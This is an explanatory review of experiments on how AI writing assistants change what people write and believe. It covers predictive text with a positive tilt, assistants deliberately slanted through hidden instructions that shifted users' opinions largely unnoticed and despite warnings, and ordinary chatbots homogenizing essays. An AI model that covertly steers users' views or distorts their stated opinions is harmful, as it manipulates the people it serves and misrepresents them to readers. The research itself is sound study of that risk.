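# How AI writing assistants change the opinions, assertiveness and style of the people they edit

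## What an assistant can change in a text, and how it is measured

A writing assistant is a language model that a person uses to suggest, draft or revise text that goes out under their own name. A language model, often called an LLM (for "large language model"), is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Writing assistants include chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI features that Microsoft and Google have added to Word and Gmail. Critics say these tools make people's opinions milder and more neutral, and make everyone sound alike.

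There is evidence for and against the hypothesis that assistants blunt what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on an assistant more often wrote essays that took no side. But in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found that readers judged writers who had AI help to be more confident and more extreme in their opinions. The two teams measured different properties of a text with different instruments, so neither result directly refutes the other.

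### Suggesting, drafting and revising

The lightest kind of help is a suggestion that appears while the writer types. The model shows a likely continuation of a few words, often in grey, and the writer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. The writer decides on each suggestion, but an accepted phrase also influences the sentence that follows it.

In drafting, the writer gives the model notes and gets back a full text. The notes can be very brief. In one condition, Röttger and colleagues gave the model only a number from 0 to 100 for how much the writer agreed with a political proposition. In another, they gave it at least two bullet points with the writer's reasons. When the model gets only the number, it has to supply all the reasons and choose how firmly to state them.

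Revising starts from a text the person has already written. The instruction may be as loose as "improve" or "rewrite", the two that Röttger and colleagues tried. Abdulhai and colleagues used five, from a general revision down to minimal edits and grammar corrections, plus two that asked the model to complete an unfinished essay or expand on its ideas. The last two resemble drafting because the model adds its own content.

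Revision is the easiest use to study because the original text can be compared with the revised one. A draft made from notes has no earlier text to compare, so Röttger and colleagues had every participant also write a paragraph unaided. In their study of essay writing, Abdulhai and colleagues instead compared two randomly assigned groups, 45 people without a model and 55 with one.

Many people also ask a chatbot for facts, ideas or criticism and then write every word themselves. Its answers may still change what they argue.

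### How many people write with AI

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is one of its three leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult US citizens, 4% used AI tools to help them write every day, 12% weekly, 7% monthly and 18% rarely, while 54% never did. Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* (2026) found similar rates of at least weekly use in a January survey of 1,144 US adults. 15% used AI at least weekly to revise something they had written, and 44% had done so at least once. For writing a paragraph or more, the figures were 15% and 40%. Revising with AI at least weekly was more common among people with a bachelor's degree (23%) than among those with no more than a high-school education (12%).

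Occasional use is therefore common, but habitual use is still limited to a minority. It is not clear that the practice is spreading among Americans. In YouGov's earlier poll *AI Uses*, 28% of respondents had used AI to draft or proofread something. In April 2026 the figure was 24%, a difference that sampling error could explain. The share is higher among people who already use AI. In a March 2026 survey of Americans by Ipsos (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, 59% of those who had used an AI service in the past week had at some point used one to write or edit text.

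YouGov also asked the people who write with AI what they do with it. Rewording particular sentences or phrases came to 45% and revising whole documents to 32%, while 38% had AI write parts of a document. Another 22% had it write entire documents, which they then edited and sent, and 14% sent such documents without editing them. (People could tick several answers.)

Work use of ChatGPT leans further towards revision. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that writing was the most common work-related task. According to Harvard's account of the study, writing requests made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those writing requests asked for changes to existing text, which includes summaries as well as edits.

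Suggestions accepted while typing are harder to count. Ipsos found that 27% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it inside another app, such as Word or Gmail, but that figure includes many other uses. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase, shown in grey, in an email may also not think of it as using AI.

It also matters how much writers edit the AI's output, because any slant the model adds reaches readers only if the writer leaves it in. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The survey covered ten kinds of work task, including data analysis, so it is at best a rough guide to writing.

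### Stance, extremity, assertiveness and similarity

Suppose a resident writes to the local newspaper: "The council should shut Mill Road to cars, because my kids can't get across it safely." An assistant could change any one of several properties of that sentence and leave the others mostly unchanged.

| What changes | The new sentence |
|---|---|
| Stance, to neutral | "There's as much against shutting Mill Road to cars as for it: my kids can't get across it safely, but the shops can't do without the trade." |
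| Assertiveness, down (hedges) | "The council should perhaps shut Mill Road to cars, because it seems my kids can't get across it safely." |
| Assertiveness, up (boosters) | "The council should clearly shut Mill Road to cars, because my kids definitely can't get across it safely." |
| Style, to a standard one | "The council should close Mill Road to cars, as my children are unable to cross it safely." |

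Stance is the side a text takes on a question, and taking no side counts as a stance. The neutral version in the table therefore changes the stance, but it states without hedging that the case is even.

Assertiveness is how firmly a text commits its author to its claims, whatever the stance. A hedge is a word or clause that weakens or limits a claim, such as "may" or "in some cases", and a booster strengthens one, such as "clearly" or "without doubt". An ungrounded qualification is a doubt or limit that the assistant adds to a claim without support in the material it has. "Perhaps" and "it seems" are ungrounded qualifications here because the resident expressed no doubt. If the resident's notes had mentioned a pedestrian crossing that works most of the day, a hedge would have been a fair correction.

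Extremity is how far a stance lies from the neutral midpoint. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, a stance *s* has an extremity of |*s* − 50|, so a text at 20 and a text at 80 are equally extreme. If an assistant pushed opponents of a proposal from 30 to 20 and an equal number of supporters from 70 to 80, the average stance would stay the same even though everyone had become more extreme. Extremity can also rise while assertiveness falls. For example, "The council should perhaps ban cars from the whole town" is hedged, but it expresses a more radical opinion about cars than the resident started with.

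Homogenization is a rise in the similarity of texts by different people, so a single sentence can't show it. Putting one letter into standard style is harmless by itself, but if an assistant does this to two hundred residents' letters, the letters page becomes more uniform even if no one's opinion has changed. Letters can also converge in content, when everyone's draft gives the same reasons, but that is a separate finding from convergence in style.

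Blunting combines a fall in extremity, a fall in assertiveness and a rise in similarity, any of which could happen without the others. They are harder to separate in readers' impressions. In Röttger and colleagues' data, perceived extremity and perceived confidence correlated at *r* = 0.60. Part of this correlation probably comes from the texts, since people with strong opinions often write firmly, and part may come from readers inferring one quality from the other.

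### How researchers measure the changes

The most direct method is to ask readers. Röttger and colleagues had each reader rate ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, 20 of them on scales from 0 to 100, without telling them who wrote the paragraphs or that AI might have been involved. About ten readers rated each paragraph, and the researchers compared the ratings of people's own paragraphs with those of the same people's AI-assisted paragraphs. Such ratings measure the effect on readers, which is what most writers care about, but they don't identify which words caused it, and readers disagree enough that a study needs many raters. If readers find the assisted paragraph firmer, the assistant may have overstated the writer's opinion or the writer may have understated it in the original, and ratings can't determine which.

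A language model can classify texts in place of human readers, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort essays on whether money leads to happiness into for, against and neutral, and used the same method to label strengths and weaknesses in about 18,000 peer reviews, more than most teams could pay people to label. But the judge may share tendencies with the models whose output it labels. In the essay study, the assistant was GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the judge. If GPT-4o tended to label balanced-sounding essays neutral even when their conclusions were plain, the count of neutral essays would be too high, and only a check against human readers would reveal the error. The three categories also don't record how strongly an essay argues, so a timid argument for a proposal and a fierce one get the same label.

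Word-category counts are much simpler. Abdulhai and colleagues used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into more than 90 categories, from pronouns to words typical of analytical thinking. They also used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. Counts of hedges and boosters also rely on word lists. The great advantage of these counts is that anyone can repeat them, but they ignore context. "Clearly" is a booster in "clearly wrong" but not in "speak clearly", and "there is nothing to fear" raises the score for fear. A tally of hedges also misses deleted claims, since an assistant can cut the boldest sentence from an essay without changing the number of hedges.

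A broader kind of count compares the whole vocabulary of two drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues turned each draft into a table of word frequencies and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tables. For frequencies *P* and *Q*, with *M* as the average of the two,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

where KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum, over all words *w*, of *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)). The result is zero when both drafts use the same words at the same rates, and it reaches its maximum when they have no word in common. It measures changes in wording only: swapping "kids" for "children" raises it, though the meaning is the same.

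Researchers use embeddings to get closer to a text's meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Homogenization appears as a rise in the average similarity between texts by different people. Abdulhai and colleagues also drew each revision as an arrow from the embedding of the first draft to that of the second. Long arrows pointing in the same direction, from essays that began far apart, suggest that the reviser is changing them all in a similar way.

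Embeddings are least reliable for detecting changes of opinion, which matter most here. "The council should shut Mill Road" and "The council should not shut Mill Road" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be very close although the stances are opposite. A change of register can also move a text's embedding some distance while the opinion stays the same. Published plots of embeddings need careful reading too, because reducing hundreds of numbers to two loses much of what separates the texts.

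### From base model to assistant

Every assistant begins as a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict text. If asked to improve a letter, a base model may well continue with another request, because that is a plausible continuation. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which tunes the model towards answers that people rate higher. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Nobody can rate every answer the model might give, so the developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers roughly as the raters would. The developer then adjusts the assistant over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best-known form of preference training.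 Other forms use a model's judgments instead of people's, or do without a separate reward model.

The raters in preference training are generally not the people who will sign the text, and they cannot be sure it says what those people meant. Röttger and colleagues think this training is the most likely source of the shifts they measured, since raters may prefer answers that seem well-informed, confident or upbeat, but their experiments did not test that explanation.

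## Experiments with assistants built to favour one side

The leanings an ordinary assistant acquires in training are hard to tell apart from the opinions of the people who use it. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that favour a chosen side and randomly assigned writers to use them. If those writers' texts then favour that side more than other writers' texts do, the assistant is the cause.

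### Predictive text with a positive tilt

*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) studied phone keyboards that suggest the next few words of a restaurant review. Online reviews are mostly favourable, so the researchers trained their program on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, but its suggestions were still biased towards the positive. Raters found 164 of 263 phrases suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than what the reviewer had originally written there, although single-word suggestions showed no clear bias.

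The researchers then had 38 people each write about four restaurants they had visited, two with a keyboard built to favour positive phrases and two with one built to favour negative phrases. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one, a gap about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content hardly changed, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered more positive than negative phrases.

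Whether the writers' opinions of the restaurants changed is less clear. After writing, they raised their star ratings by an average of 0.27 with the positive keyboard and 0.1 with the negative one, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance. Opinions of restaurants are also hard to influence, because the reviewer has already eaten there.

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue in a chat app that offered some of them Google's suggested replies. People with access to the suggested replies sent slightly more positive messages, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference when they excluded those replies from the analysis.

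A second experiment, with 291 pairs, compared conversations with positive suggested replies, negative ones, Google's own and none. Conversations were more negative with the negative suggestions than with the positive ones (*d* = 0.35, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual cases vary). Google's suggestions had about the same effect as the positive ones, but conversations with them were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions. The differences again nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested replies that people had sent. The tone changed because people sent the suggestions, and seeing them had little effect on what people typed themselves.

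### A slanted assistant and a question about social media

Unlike keyboards and ready-made replies, the assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was built to favour one side. The study tested whether it could change the stance people take on a public question, and whether they would still hold that stance afterwards.

Researchers asked 1,506 American adults to reply, in at least five sentences, to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. 507 wrote unaided, 508 had an assistant that favoured the view that it is good, and 491 had one that favoured the view that it is bad. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word or ask for new ones.

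The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The researchers first tried to slant its suggestions by placing a hidden instruction before the writer's text, but when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions supported that side too. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had already begun.

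Five hundred other people then judged the 9,223 sentences in the posts. In the unaided group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good, while the rest argued both or neither. Sentences by people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and sentences by people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These multiples come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds. If they are odds ratios, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, which is less than double.

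The researchers also averaged the judgments on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 towards its own side (*d* = 0.5). Wholesale copying was not the main cause, since people wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant. About a quarter of people accepted no suggestions, while a tenth let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post.

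After the writing task, participants answered a survey on whether social media was good for society. Of the unaided writers, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Both effects are less than half the size of the effect on the posts. The two scales are not identical, but the assistants appear to have changed the posts more than the writers' opinions, so a reader who inferred a writer's opinion from the post would have been somewhat misled.

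Few of the writers noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those who already leaned towards the side it favoured said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who leaned the other way. Even in this second group, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument. The two groups are approximate, because the researchers asked about people's initial views only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly shifted how people remembered them.

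### Four more topics, with opinions measured in advance

The earlier evidence was limited to one topic and one survey. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues, was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and broadened that evidence with two preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data) involving 2,582 people in total.

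In the first experiment, reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The final survey mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

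People who used the slanted assistant ended up, on average, nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says the scale ran from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). A shift of that size would not turn many committed opponents into supporters, but it could tip people who were undecided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

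The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. For example, after someone typed "In my view", it suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while the control group did not move. This is stronger evidence than the social media study because the earlier answers make it possible to see how individuals changed without relying on their memories of what they used to think.

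Four of the six authors also worked on the 2023 study. The result now covers six topics and three models, but a replication by a separate team would add more confidence than another topic. Some independent support comes from Dhillon and colleagues, who also found that AI influenced opinions, especially when it suggested whole paragraphs (cited in *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé, 2026).

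#### People who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of people with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports that people who used none of the text had attitudes closer to the AI's position. Williams-Ceci was less specific, telling Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the overall average shifted with these people included.

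If people who refused the suggestions did move towards the assistant's side, the result is surprising, because people who refuse suggestions are more likely to disagree with them. Jakesch and colleagues found that writers with opposing views accepted fewer suggestions, so one would expect the refusers to be further from the assistant's side than the average unaided writer. The result also seems to conflict with Hohenstein and colleagues, who found that suggestions changed the tone of conversations only when people sent them. But a ready-made reply in a chat app is short and usually gives no reasons, whereas a 24-word suggestion about the death penalty can contain a whole argument, which a person can remember even after refusing the suggestion.

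#### Why warnings failed

About three-quarters of the people who got slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

The result surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. How widely it applies depends on what people were told. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is vague enough to ignore. But Mor Naaman, a co-author, told Scientific American that the team warned people more specifically that the AI would be, or had been, biased. A warning that identified the biased suggestion when it appeared might work better, and Williams-Ceci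 has proposed testing warnings shown alongside the suggestions.

People may also accept a distortion they know about. Röttger and colleagues found that writers preferred text from ordinary assistants even when they knew how it distorted their opinions. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

### How evaluating a suggestion replaces forming a thought

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain Naaman's habit by examining what happens between a suggestion appearing and the text changing. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed each of them straight afterwards. They replayed the whole writing session on screen, pausing when a suggestion appeared to ask what the person had been thinking at that moment.

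People writing unaided pause to search their memory for an experience or a reason, then put it into words. One participant, for example, began by recalling that his wife had lost friends over political arguments online. But when writers with the assistant paused for a second or two, it showed them a complete sentence, often before they had finished the thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one complained.

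The writer then only has to decide whether they agree with a sentence about social media, which takes less effort than working out what they think about it. Most participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some if it merely did not contradict them. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A person can agree with each of those sentences and still believe that the benefits outweigh the harms, but because the suggestions all favour one side, the finished post contains only the harms.

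After accepting a sentence, writers shortened it, changed words they would not use, or added an example from their lives. One accepted a general claim that social media connects people, then felt he should explain why he had said it, and wrote about his own experience. He also deleted "overall" from the suggestion that "overall, social media is good for society", because he was not sure that it was. The assistant had stated the claim more firmly than he would have. More often, writers changed the wording but kept the assistant's main idea.

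People felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Some who resisted it still ended up writing about the topics it raised. Two people who disliked the suggestions wrote rebuttals to them, and another, a trained writer, typed as fast as he could so that no suggestion would have time to appear.

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1,291 of the sessions recorded by the 2023 social media study. People with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster than the unaided group. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds in total, whereas similar pauses in the unaided group would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds. The researchers treat the difference as a minimum estimate of the time people spent weighing suggestions.

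They also sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their post mentioned it were about four times as high. Counting only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. This fits the interviews, but the causation could partly run the other way. The assistant continues what the writer has begun, so someone writing about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. Those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

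### Why opinions move

The simplest explanation, haste, can't account for all of these results. Paid participants want to finish, and accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence. In the social media study, posts written in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38 points on the scale from −1 to 1, which was more than average. But posts that took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20 (*d* = 0.34), and haste can't explain the later survey results, because no assistant was suggesting answers there.

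Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked them what the study was about, however, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The failed warnings are further evidence against this explanation. Someone eager to please who was told that the assistant was biased would presumably try to show that it had not swayed them.

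Another possibility is that the assistant just supplied good arguments. A person who had never thought about the Eighth Amendment might reasonably change their mind about the death penalty after reading about it, without being manipulated. The static list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments once can't be the whole explanation. But people read the list before they began writing, whereas the assistant presented its arguments one at a time as they wrote, fitted to the sentence in progress. Better timing and more repetition might make the same arguments more persuasive, even if writing them down has no special effect.

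Jakesch and colleagues also found that assisted writers' posts differed from those of unaided writers by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. They see this as further evidence against persuasion by argument, because the posts should have drifted towards the assistant's side if its reasons were gradually convincing people. This is not decisive, since a single good reason in the first suggestion could produce the same pattern.

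Writing plays a larger role in self-persuasion, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have produced or developed them themselves. Williams-Ceci mentioned three versions of this idea to Dolan. In cognitive dissonance, people might notice a conflict between their opinion and what they have just written, and change the opinion to remove it. In self-perception, they might infer their opinion from their own text, much as an observer would. In biased scanning, writing on one side might leave that side's reasons foremost in their minds when they take the survey.

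Cognitive dissonance fits the evidence least well, because most people noticed neither a slant nor any influence on their argument. Self-perception applies best to people without a settled opinion, which might explain why the restaurant reviewers' star ratings hardly moved. But it can't easily explain a shift in anyone who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also changed what that person wrote unaided. Biased scanning requires only that the suggestions bring some reasons to mind and crowd out others, which is close to what the 19 interviewees described. It is therefore the most plausible of the three, but also the hardest to distinguish from the effect of reading arguments at the right moment. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. One way to separate biased scanning from the effect of reading alone would be to show some writers suggestions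 they can read but not insert.

### From planted slants to ordinary assistants

These experiments show that an assistant can move its users' opinions, but not whether ordinary assistants do, because the researchers deliberately made the slants strong. In the social media study, before the researchers added the hidden instruction beside the latest sentence, the model tended to go along with writers who argued firmly for the other side. An assistant that goes along with its users in this way might reinforce their opinions more often than it reverses them.

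On the other hand, a weak slant could matter more in ordinary use, because many people use the same assistant every week, while the participants used theirs once, for a few minutes. Jakesch and colleagues argue that small shifts could add up across repeated use and millions of users. The shifts could also fade within a day. Neither their study nor the one by Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed people long enough to tell.

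Writers resist a slanted assistant more when the slant runs against what they already expect. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions that either always matched gender stereotypes or always went against them. Suggestions against stereotype, such as "she" for a president, produced more stories against stereotype in some scenarios. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than they overrode those that matched the stereotype, and stories against stereotype did not become the majority in any scenario. Longer suggestions might have had more effect, since single words are a weak form of help.

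The experiments also do not show that assistants make opinions milder. Moving everyone towards one side can make a person's opinion more or less extreme, depending on where they start. On the five-point scale, a shift of half a point towards "yes" takes a firm opponent from 1 to 1.5, closer to neutral, and a supporter from 4 to 4.5, further from it. In the social media study, the average unaided post was slightly critical, at about −0.1. The average was roughly −0.4 with the critical assistant and roughly 0.2 with the favourable one, so both were further from neutral than the unaided average. The comparison groups had no assistant, so neither study can show what a balanced assistant would have done.

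One experiment varied the assistant's assertiveness rather than its stance. Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to email their manager to request a promotion. Some got self-assured suggestions from GPT-4, some got hesitant ones, and some got none. Usable data came from 738 people. Those with the self-assured assistant took 55% of their text from it on average, against 45% for those with the hesitant one, although they felt less in control of the writing. The study measured reliance and the writers' feelings about the email, but not how firm it sounded to a reader. The result suggests that writers filter out some hesitancy when they have the choice, at least when requesting a promotion, where sounding unsure could hurt their chances. They might accept more of it in an apology.

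## Essays written or revised with an ordinary assistant

An everyday chatbot's tendencies may change what its users argue, even though nobody has set it up to favor a particular view. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for such changes when people wrote an essay with a chatbot available and when models revised essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

### A hundred essays on money and happiness

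For the writing trial, the researchers paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly chose 45 to write without AI, who would lose the payment if they used it. The other 55 had GPT-4o mini in a chat window and could use it as much or as little as they liked. The researchers suggested treating it as a partner for discussing ideas.

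In a pilot with eight people, about half hardly used the chatbot to write, so the researchers decided in advance to treat light and heavy users separately. Light users were those who said that AI had produced less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs were consistent with this. Of the 55 participants, 28 were light users and 27 were heavy users. Twelve of the 55 refused to let the chatbot write any of their essay.

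GPT-4o labelled every essay, and neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. Abdulhai and colleagues at one point describe this relative rise as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which sounds as if most essays had switched. Their test statistic (*t* = 2.439 with 69 degrees of freedom) allows a rough estimate of the shares. If the test compared the proportions of neutral essays, about 42% of the control essays and 72% of the heavy users' essays were neutral, a difference of about eight essays in groups this small.

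The paper gives the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the chatbot made no difference) as 0.017 beneath the chart and as "p < 0.036" in the text. Both can be true, but only 0.017 matches the test statistic. That statistic also implies 71 essays, whereas 45 and 27 add up to 72. These slips are small, but the result is fragile. The p-value would probably have risen above the usual threshold of 0.05 if human readers had disagreed with GPT-4o about two or three of the heavy users' neutral essays.

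The loss of voice is much clearer. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group did (p = 0.0385) and far less in their own voice (p < 0.001). The test statistics correspond to a *d* of about 0.5 for creativity and a very large 1.4 for voice. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written every word, and they reported about as much struggle even though they had handed over most of the work.

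Abdulhai and colleagues call this combination a "paradox of preferences". It may be less paradoxical than that, since someone paid $8 to answer a set question may not mind whether the answer sounds like them, though they might mind if it were a wedding speech. The trial also detected no difference in satisfaction, but it was too small to show that satisfaction was equal.

A version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, describes a trial with 50 users, who reported the same loss of creativity and voice. If the 100 participants include those 50, and the researchers saw the first results before recruiting more people, p-values close to 0.05 are a little too low.

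### Heavy users chose to be heavy users

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they acknowledge that they then split the people who had it by whether those people chose to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money may be the most likely to ask a chatbot for one, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. People who find writing hard may also differ from the rest. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale.

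People were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, so the fair comparison is between all 55 who had it and all 45 who did not. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, about 57% of the chatbot group would have written neutral essays, compared with 42% of the control group. With 100 people, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, however. Random assignment should put about the same proportion of undecided people in each group. If the chatbot changed nobody's stance and the undecided became heavy users, few of them would be left among the light users, and only about 4 of those 28 would have written neutral essays. The light users would then be far more opinionated than the control group. But in the researchers' plot of embeddings, light users' essays are scattered among the control essays, while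 heavy users' essays form a tight cluster of their own. Embeddings capture stance poorly, so this is only weak evidence that the chatbot had some effect of its own.

The published chat logs fit a mixture of the two explanations. One heavy user asked for ideas and then dictated a thesis: people need some money to meet their basic needs, but money alone cannot bring true happiness. The chatbot wrote this up, one paragraph per request. Abdulhai and colleagues present the essay as "a neutral balanced take", but the balance was in the user's instructions. (The chatbot's list of ideas had included a similar point, so it may have influenced the choice.)

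Another heavy user left more to the chatbot, asking for an objective opening, then a more subjective passage, then one that did justice to both. When they typed "Now reach a conclusion", it concluded that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted". Earlier they had asked it the essay question directly, and it had replied that one could analyse the question from both perspectives. A user who wants the chatbot to decide but gets this answer will end up with a neutral essay unless they decide for themselves.

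Both essays also cite the same 2010 study of income and well-being and its threshold of $75,000 a year. The three unaided essays that the researchers published mention divorcing celebrities, a remark by Jim Carrey and the cost of plastic surgery, but no studies. Compared with the control group, heavy users across the trial relied more on statistics, used about half as many pronouns and used a third more adjectives.

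Light use still had some effect. Light users cited expert opinion, which people without the chatbot rarely did. One of them pasted in a draft that read "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". After two rounds of suggestions, the corresponding sentence described money as "not strictly necessary". The draft was already undecided, so its stance didn't change, but the revision dropped the booster "clearly" and added the hedge "strictly".

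### How neutral is a neutral essay?

"Does money lead to happiness?" is an unusual question for testing whether people take sides, because many sensible answers begin with "it depends". One unaided writer argued that money can lead to happiness when it pays for food, safety and medical care, but not when people use it to impress others. The heavy user who dictated a thesis argued almost the same thing. A judge with only three labels could reasonably call either essay neutral or give it a side, and a slight difference in wording might decide which. Some of the extra neutral essays may therefore contain a definite but qualified answer. A letter to the council about closing Mill Road would be a harder test, because the council has to close the road or leave it open.

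Abdulhai and colleagues go further and infer that the AI-written essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". But a neutral essay accurately conveys the view of someone with no strong opinion. Unlike Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who asked about their four political topics beforehand, Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask people what they thought about money before the writing began. They did ask an open-ended question at the end about how well the essay reflected people's views, but the ratings covered only voice, creativity, satisfaction and effort.

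### Revising essays from before ChatGPT

Heavy users might have been lazy, so the researchers then tested a use that seems more responsible, in which people write the essay first and ask a model only to revise it. They used ArgRewrite-v2, a collection of essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, as if writing for the opinion page of a local newspaper. An expert commented on everything from the draft's claims and evidence to its word choice, and the student then revised it.

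Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts, with the same comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own. Every model revised every essay, which removes the problem of self-selection. But a student who revises an essay can add things they have thought of since the first draft, while the model has only the draft and the comments, so even a very good editor's revision would differ somewhat from the student's.

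The models changed the essays far more than the students did. The table shows how each revision differed from the first draft when the instruction was only to revise the essay.

| Measure | Students' own revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in vocabulary (0 = no change) | Mostly 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 on average for Claude Haiku, above 0.7 in many essays for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% change | Down 40–60% |
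| Adjectives | Typically under 5% change | Up 57–90% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% change | Up 37–54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% change | Up 24–38% |

The embeddings also showed that students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while all three models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. GPT-5 mini moved them furthest and Claude Haiku least. This uniformity is evidence of homogenization as well as change. However, a uniform change of register could produce much of the movement, and the loss of pronouns shows that the register did change. A writer needs the word "I" to describe a roommate's accident or the pleasure of driving, but not to discuss "autonomous systems".

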